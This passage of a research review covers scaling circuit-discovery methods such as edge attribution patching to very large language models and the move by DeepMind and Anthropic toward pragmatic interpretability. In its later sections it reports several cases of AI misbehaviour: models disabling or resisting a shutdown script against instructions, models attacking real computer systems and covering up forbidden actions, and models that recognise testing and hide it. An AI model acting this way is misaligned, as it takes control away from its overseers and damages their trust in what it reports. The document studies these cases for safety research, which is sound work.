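| Share of the average effect that remained | 91.2% | 92.8% |

Later switches accounted for nearly all the error but less than half of the effect. Going from five steps to twenty changed the error by less than 2% in either model.

Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that records what the unselected experts would have produced and estimates the effect of switching to them. On Qwen3.6, it found 79% of the five most influential combinations of replacements, compared with 63% for five-step correction and 54% for attribution patching. But it currently takes more computation than making the replacements and measuring the result. The experiments covered three layers and one token position, and the gains were smaller in 16-bit arithmetic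 than in 32-bit.

The results suggest that a practical compromise is to fix the choice of experts while computing gradient scores, then let it vary when patching the top candidates. Components that matter mainly because they change which experts are chosen could still score too low.

Fixing the experts also requires choosing which prompt's experts to use, since the clean and corrupted prompts may use different ones. An expert that runs on only one prompt has an output of zero on the other, so EAP would count its entire output as the change.

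### Recounting the edges in DeepSeek-V4-Pro

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the dimensions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The model has 61 layers, has a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide, and uses 49 billion parameters per token. The estimate below assumes 128 heads per layer, as in the earlier DeepSeek-V3, which has the same depth and width. The estimate also counts each layer's experts as one node and treats each head as having its own keys and values, so the total is too high if heads share them.

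| | GPT-3 | Llama-3.1-405B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 175 billion | 405 billion | 49 billion |
| Weights at 16 bits | 350 GB | 810 GB | 3.2 TB |
| Node outputs per token, full width | 229 MB | 533 MB | 113 MB |
| Edges | 128 million | 147 million | 91 million |
| EAP, in forward-pass equivalents | 13 | 10 | 17 |
| EAP, 1,000 pairs | 11 minutes | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
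| Patching every edge, 1,000 pairs | 213 years | 570 years | 42 years |

*Times are for 15-token prompts at 10¹⁴ operations per second.*

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, but EAP takes less than half as long because most of the experts are inactive for any given token. All of them still have to be in memory, since different tokens use different ones. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill 40 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, or ten at 4 bits.

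Treating each active expert as its own node changes the edge count little. With six routed experts and one shared expert per layer, the total rises from 91 million to about 97 million for a single token. Other parts of the design cause more trouble:

- The first three layers choose experts by hash routing, which normally depends on the token's identity. EAP-IG blends two tokens' embeddings, and a mixture of "John" and "Sally" has no identity, so the researcher has to choose one.
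- Some attention layers select 1,024 compressed entries to attend to and ignore the rest. A patch can change this selection abruptly, just as it can change the experts.
- The V4 design also includes mHC (manifold-constrained hyper-connections), which carries several residual streams in parallel and mixes them between layers. A node's input is then no longer a plain sum of earlier outputs, so an edge's score has to include the mixing weights.

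The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash departs further from the standard graph. Its first 20 layers act as an encoder and its last 20 as a decoder (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). The decoder's long-range attention takes its keys and values from the encoder's output, and most prompt tokens skip much of the decoder. Many edges in the standard formula therefore don't exist, and others exist only at certain tokens, so a researcher has to draw a new graph before counting edges.

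### Separating token positions

EAP normally adds up an edge's scores over all tokens. In a long prompt, an edge that scores +100 at one token and −100 at another gets a total of zero. An edge with a small effect at hundreds of tokens can also outrank one with a large effect at a single token.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both problems on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Preventing scores from cancelling across positions changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while drawing different prompts changed only 3.9%. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position, instead of by the sum of absolute scores, changed 17.5%.

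Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each token. It also adds edges between positions, which show where a head gets its information. To score one of these edges, PEAP replaces a query, key or value at one token, recomputes the head's output exactly, and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. The recomputation includes the softmax, so saturated attention causes less error than in EAP.

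On the Greater-Than task, PEAP's circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits and were about as faithful. An ordinary circuit must include an edge at every position or at none, while PEAP can keep it at only the positions where it matters.

Prompts of different lengths are harder to combine, because the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues use a schema that divides every prompt into spans with the same roles. "War" and the longer "Black Plague" can both fill the subject span, for example. The program adds the scores within each span and averages them across prompts. A language model can write and apply the schema, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from schemas written by people.

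For edges within a position, PEAP needs no more dot products than EAP, but it has to store many more scores. On GPT-3, a 15-token prompt has 1.9 billion such edges, and a 1,000-token prompt has 128 billion, whose scores would fill about 500 GB. Grouping the tokens into ten spans would reduce this to about 5 GB. Edges between positions need additional storage, and their number grows with the square of the prompt's length.

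### Generated reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Patching an early token can make the model write different text, so the positions in the clean and patched runs no longer match. The usual metric also covers only the next token, while a reasoning trace may contain thousands of tokens.

Researchers can avoid the first problem by fixing the text and studying one step at a time. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the heads behind particular steps, such as choosing which premise to use next. Its corrupted prompts keep the same format and length but change a fact or rule, so that the model should choose a different token at that step. This works for synthetic logic problems, but such prompt pairs would be much harder to write for a model's free-form reasoning about a software bug.

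Testing heads one at a time may also miss the mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) found that patching a single head never moved the model's output meaningfully towards its output when prompted to reason. The researchers then selected the most influential heads for each part of speech and patched them all together. Patching a set like this can show that the heads matter jointly without showing how they are connected.

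*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses EAP-IG to find which attention heads become important when further training turns a model into a reasoning model. It compares circuits before and after training, which is a simpler problem than tracing a whole chain of reasoning.

Memory becomes a problem again with long traces. For 10,000 tokens, the node outputs of a GPT-3-sized model would take 47 GB in compact form and 2.3 TB at full width. Explaining the full trace would also require a metric for every step that matters, and a separate backward pass for each metric the researcher wants to analyze separately.

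### Getting access to the weights

Outside researchers can't run any of these methods on a closed model, because the methods require access to its internal values. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four highest-ranked models on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. Open models trailed by about four months on average, so outside researchers with the necessary hardware can still study models close to the best.

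Few researchers have run these methods on very large models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Better open models were available by then, so they suspect that researchers used weaker ones partly because of engineering and hardware constraints.

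Two tools help researchers run these methods on very large models. NNsight is a Python library for reading and changing a model's internal values, including its gradients. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service that keeps large models loaded. A researcher writes an experiment in NNsight, which turns it into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF. NDIF gives the same graph to every GPU that holds a slice of the model, runs the experiment, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

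Sharing a loaded model saves loading time, which grows with model size. In tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, sending experiments to NDIF added a roughly constant delay and was faster overall for models of 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF gives out free access keys, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B among its models. The service uses DeltaAI, a computing cluster that NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes as part of the project's publicly funded resources.

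Developers of closed models decide who can run these methods on them. Anthropic has had an internal system for this kind of work, Garçon, since at least 2021. NDIF's design would let a company offer outside researchers experiments on a model without handing over its weights.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) is the most detailed circuit study of a model this large. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The model has 80 layers of 64 heads, so it has about 40 million edges.

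The questions came from six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does well. Each prompt listed four answers labelled A to D and ended just before the letter. The researchers wanted to know how the model gets from the right answer's text to its letter, not how it knows the answer. Smaller models can't match the answer to its letter. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, and failed even when the question only asked which option matched a given word. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% on MMLU.

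The analysis began at the output. Multiplying the output of a head or MLP by the model's final matrix gives its direct contribution to the four letters' logits. One forward pass per prompt was enough to measure all 5,200 heads and MLPs. When these contributions were averaged over 128 prompts, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive direct contributions.

The next step was to patch these 45 nodes with values from a question that had a different correct letter. When the researchers patched all 45 together, the model mostly switched to the other question's letter, with nearly its normal accuracy. They sorted the heads by where they attend:

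- **Correct Letter heads** attend to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit.
- **Single Letter heads** mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right.
- **Uniform heads** attend about equally to all four letters.
- **Amplification heads** attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen information that is already there.

Path patching showed that the Correct Letter heads depend on earlier heads, which the researchers call content gatherers. These attend to the text of the right answer and carry information from it to the final token, where it shapes the Correct Letter heads' queries to match the corresponding label. The most important content gatherer, head 18 in layer 24, had little direct effect on the output but a very large total effect.

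Lieberum and colleagues also tried to find out what the queries and keys represent. Each is a vector of 128 numbers, but keeping only three directions, apart from the average, worked just as well on the original questions. They guessed that these directions mean "the *n*th item in a list" and tested this by changing the prompts. Changing the punctuation had no effect. When random capital letters replaced A to D, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly and the Correct Letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The explanation was partly right, but the heads also depend on the particular letters.

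The study left much of the rest unexplained. It didn't trace how the model knows which answer is right, or how the content gatherers find that answer's text. The two nodes with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, for no clear reason. When B was the right answer, nearly all 45 nodes appeared to hurt performance if patched alone. Backup behaviour might explain this, but the researchers didn't confirm it.

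The study shows that patching works on a 70-billion-parameter model and can reveal a meaningful part of a mechanism. However, it covered only the last part of the circuit, and people had to inspect attention patterns by hand, which the researchers describe as very labour-intensive.

### The largest runs since then

Llama-3.1-405B appears to be the largest model used in a published patching study of this kind, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. They ran most of the experiments on Llama-3-70B and repeated them on the 405B model in 8-bit form through NDIF.

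They found that the model first marks each character, object and drink by its order in the story. At the final token, it retrieves the marker for the right drink and uses it to look up the drink. In Llama-3-70B, they replaced the residual stream at the final token with values from another story. Doing this in layers 34 to 52 changed the marker, so the model named the other drink in the original story. Doing it after layer 56 made the model name the drink from the other story.

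Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B, which is good evidence for the mechanism. They patched the whole residual stream, one layer at a time, so the result shows where the information is but not which edges carry it. Testing every layer on 80 stories takes about 10,000 patched passes, while testing every edge on a single prompt pair would take 147 million. They also lacked the computing power to repeat the tests that isolate particular directions within the stream.

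*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a circuit of components. It used path patching to find the heads that copy an answer from a supplied document, and lists 13 such heads for Llama-3-70B. In the smaller models it studied most closely, about 10 heads were enough when the model answered from the document, but more than 30 were needed when it answered from memory. The main analysis covers components that affect the output directly, so, like the Chinchilla study, it mostly describes the end of the circuit.

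The largest models studied with gradient methods have just over 30 billion parameters. Zhang, Zheng and Wang scored MLP neurons in Qwen3-32B, and Xu and colleagues scored expert replacements in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Both studies scored nodes, and there appears to be no published run of EAP or EAP-IG on the edges of a model with more than 30 billion parameters, so there are no measurements of the hardware or running time such a run needs.

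| Model | Study | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | Prakash and colleagues | Residual stream, by layer and token |
| Chinchilla 70B | Lieberum and colleagues | Heads and MLPs near the output, and some of their inputs |
| Llama-3-70B | Basu and colleagues | Heads for copying answers from a document |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Xu and colleagues | Expert replacements in three layers |
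| Qwen3-32B | Zhang, Zheng and Wang | MLP neurons |
| CodeLlama-13B | Bhaskar and colleagues | All edges, by Edge Pruning |

Edge-level work more often uses models of up to around 8 billion parameters, for which one GPU is enough. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a single 80 GB A100, but could not patch the edges individually on that hardware.

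Nobody has published an edge-level run on a much larger model, and the amount of computation doesn't explain why. Running EAP on Llama-3.1-405B with 1,000 short prompt pairs would take about 20 minutes of processor time. But the weights alone need at least eleven 80 GB GPUs at 16 bits, and the software has to split the model across them, run a backward pass and separate the output of every head.

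## Do developers of the largest models still seek complete circuits?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the weights, hardware and expertise to look for circuits in very large models, but complete circuits are no longer the main goal of either company's interpretability team. Someone has to turn a scored graph into an explanation, and both teams decided that other work would produce useful results sooner. The price of processor time explains little of the change.

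### From a scored graph to an explanation

To turn edge scores into an explanation, a researcher has to work out what each node responds to and how later nodes use its output, then test that account by changing the model or the prompt.

Few studies report how long it takes to understand a circuit. The clearest figure is from Leo Gao (2025), who says in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that one researcher-day is often enough to fully understand a circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse models.

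The quotation-mark circuit in those models has nine edges. At nine edges a day, the 1,041-edge circuit in CodeLlama-13B would take about 116 working days, and probably longer, because CodeLlama is an ordinary model whose heads can each have several functions. By comparison, scoring every edge of GPT-3 with EAP-IG takes about 22 minutes of processor time for 1,000 short prompt pairs. The labour estimate is very rough, but the gap is so wide that faster scoring would hardly shorten the whole job.

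Failed attempts add to the labour. Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How much of the work can AI agents do?

AI agents already do parts of this work. Goodfire's agents experiment on single neurons and write descriptions of them, and Cammarata wants to test explanations of whole networks with experiments "at agentic scale". Automatic description has improved much since 2023, when a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

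The best evidence that agents can do a whole investigation comes from auditing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool that translates a model's activations into text. The agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

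Finding a hidden problem doesn't require tracing the circuit behind it. No published work appears to measure how often an agent can turn a scored graph for a new task into an explanation that survives testing, or how many researcher hours this saves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists automation among the field's unsolved problems.

Agents can also produce wrong explanations faster than people can check them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this danger to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, an agent that tested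 10,000 false explanations at a 5% false-positive rate would accept about 500 of them.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A useful control would be to give the agent an untrained copy of the model and check whether it produces a plausible explanation of that too.

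### What the two teams changed

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They try the simplest methods first and measure progress by results on a "proxy task", a concrete test that stands in for the real goal. The eight authors include Nanda, Conmy and Kramár, who led the work on attribution patching, ACDC and AtP*, so the team knew what circuit discovery could do.

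Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour but had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team took a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use, and subtracted the difference in their activations from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The team needed only two forward passes to compute the difference and did not have to find a circuit.

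Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms, broken down into components and their interactions. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, though it continues some basic research.

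### Compute, incomplete explanations and urgency

A team could give up on complete circuits because it has too little compute, because its explanations leave too much out, or because it has too little time, and more processors would solve only the first problem.

DeepMind's researchers found that methods that use a model's internals took a lot of computing power on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To investigate why the model sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even after being told to allow the shutdown, they read its written reasoning instead. The reasoning suggested that the behaviour came from confusion between two conflicting instructions, to finish the maths problems and to accept shutdown. Nanda and colleagues report that Gemini always complied when they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority. Some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted under the same instruction, and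 the DeepMind team couldn't investigate why because those models are closed.

Making the nodes readable takes far more computation than scoring the edges. A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-3 would take an estimated five times as much computation as training GPT-3 did. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to replace the best ordinary ones. Experiments on very large models are also slow, and every complication in a method adds settings to tune and places for bugs.

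Most of the DeepMind team's objections would remain even with unlimited computation. Backup components hide the effect of a patch, and models now act over many steps, sampling text and calling software tools. Sparse autoencoders also leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. Larger autoencoders capture concepts that were previously part of the error, which suggests that it contains real structure.

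The team guesses that networks have some legible structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Circuit research has succeeded mostly on the legible part. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers still lack a clear account of what counts as a circuit. If so, there is no agreed meaning of a "complete" circuit, and making the search faster can't solve that problem.

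A team could believe that complete explanations are possible but will arrive too late. Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value results within two to five years because advanced AI might arrive that soon.

Anthropic has more immediate reasons. It needs to explain incidents soon after they happen, such as when its models attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading a model's written reasoning was enough in DeepMind's shutdown investigation, but this method will become less reliable if models do more of their reasoning internally. That makes tools for inspecting activations more urgent, though complete circuits remain just as hard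 to find.

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and reduced their reconstruction error, but couldn't say what a lower error would let anyone do. The researchers learned more from trying practical tasks. They had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

### Probes, lenses and translated activations

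A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values. To build one, a researcher collects prompts with and without some property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, and stores the residual stream *x* at one layer. The researcher then fits a vector *w* and a constant *b* so that *w* · *x* + *b* is positive when the property is present. Running the probe takes one dot product per token, the same arithmetic as scoring one edge with EAP, so it adds almost no computation to the model's normal forward pass.

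A probe can show whether a concept chosen in advance is readable at one layer, but not whether the model uses it. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that probes and steering vectors work better than sparse autoencoders for known concepts, while sparse autoencoders are better at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, doesn't require choosing a concept first. A Jacobian is a matrix of gradients, which measure how fast each number in a later vector changes with each number in an earlier one. Averaging Jacobians over many token positions gives one fixed matrix for each layer. Multiplying an activation by this matrix estimates how the activation tends to affect the model's later output, and the lens displays the result as a list of tokens.

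Some positions have very noisy gradients, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and learns a weight for each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard the bad groups. The J++ lens also uses layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind RelP. In their preliminary tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning more reliably than the original did.

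A natural language autoencoder gives a fuller description. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods.

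The table estimates the computation for a model of GPT-3's size and 15-token prompts.

| Method | Preparation | One use | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1,000, for 1,000 labelled prompts | 1 | Is this concept present? |
| Jacobian lens, all layers | 25 million, for 1,000 prompts | 1.4 | Which concepts are present? |
| Natural language autoencoder | Training two copies of the model | 8, for 100 words or so about one token | What does this activation represent? |
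| EAP-IG | None | 25 per prompt pair | Which connections affect this behaviour? |

*Costs are in forward-pass equivalents and include running the model itself.*

The preparation figure for the lens is based on an assumed one backward pass for each of the 12,288 numbers in the residual stream. At that rate, fitting a lens takes 15 days at 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 1,000 times as much computation as running EAP-IG on 1,000 prompt pairs. The lens saves computation only because researchers can reuse it on any prompt, while an EAP-IG run covers one behaviour. Training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 13,000 times as much computation as fitting the lens.

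None of the tools that use less compute shows how a concept arose or which later components use it. In the Dallas example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lens might have shown "Texas" at a middle layer, but only a circuit could show that it came from "Dallas" and influenced "Austin". The lens also applies the same matrix to every prompt, so it can't show how attention moved information between the tokens of a particular prompt.

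The Sonnet 4.5 experiment left a similar question open. Subtracting the vector might have led to bad behaviour by removing the model's belief that it was being tested, or it might have caused the behaviour directly because the vector contained concepts related to misalignment. Nanda and colleagues doubt the second explanation but say researchers have to check for it. A circuit that traced the vector's effects through later layers could help distinguish the two.

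*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a similar complaint about natural language autoencoders. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the model writing the description may describe thoughts that were never there. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

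### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao answered the DeepMind team four days after its announcement, speaking in a personal capacity rather than for OpenAI. Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a running program instead of guessing from a few printed messages. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may also fail without warning, and researchers who know why it works can better judge whether it will still work on a different kind of model.

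Gao agrees that the work needs measurable progress and says it has good measures. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of explanations, which leaves plenty of room to improve. The circuit for indirect object identification had 26 whole heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. The newer sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao hopes that a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build the next one.

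One commenter replied that full human understanding is unattainable because a capable model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up details as needed doesn't solve this, since being certain of even one answer requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter saw little difference between settling for good but fallible explanations and taking the pragmatic approach.

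That reply is a convincing argument against seeking certainty, but a less convincing one against trying to understand much more than researchers do now. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts points out that biologists haven't given up on studying living things, and neural networks should be easier to study because people designed and built them. Another commenter on Gao's essay raised a risk of relying on signals that take little compute. If developers train a model until a probe stops detecting a problem, the problem may persist in a form the probe can't detect. A check based on understanding the mechanism might be harder to fool, and that understanding would help developers fix the cause.

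DeepMind's critics also objected to choosing research by its expected use. One asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical benefits of theories they had not yet thought of. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025 (2025)* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. Its *Reverse engineering* page puts the number working on reverse-engineering at 100 to 200, so the field remains active despite the change at two companies.

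*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training AI assistants to interpret models. In its main example, one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another uses only that list to predict the model's behaviour and answer questions about it. Such an assistant should improve with more data and computation, and it is hard to get similar gains by adding researchers' time. But accurate predictions don't guarantee that the model uses the listed concepts, so people would still need to test the answers by changing the model.

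Goodfire is optimistic for a different reason. It argues that the components may not need untangling at all. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable and had helped persuade the field that networks mix unrelated concepts. The new version had ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and data, and Cammarata could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

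If the same holds for the largest language models, researchers could avoid training a transcoder, which takes an enormous amount of compute. They would still have to work out how the neurons interact, and the result might come too late for the incidents that concern Anthropic. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the closed labs knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on those labs' models, and proposes testing any explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does. The essay's suggested test cases include jailbreaks, nonsense text and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

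According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.
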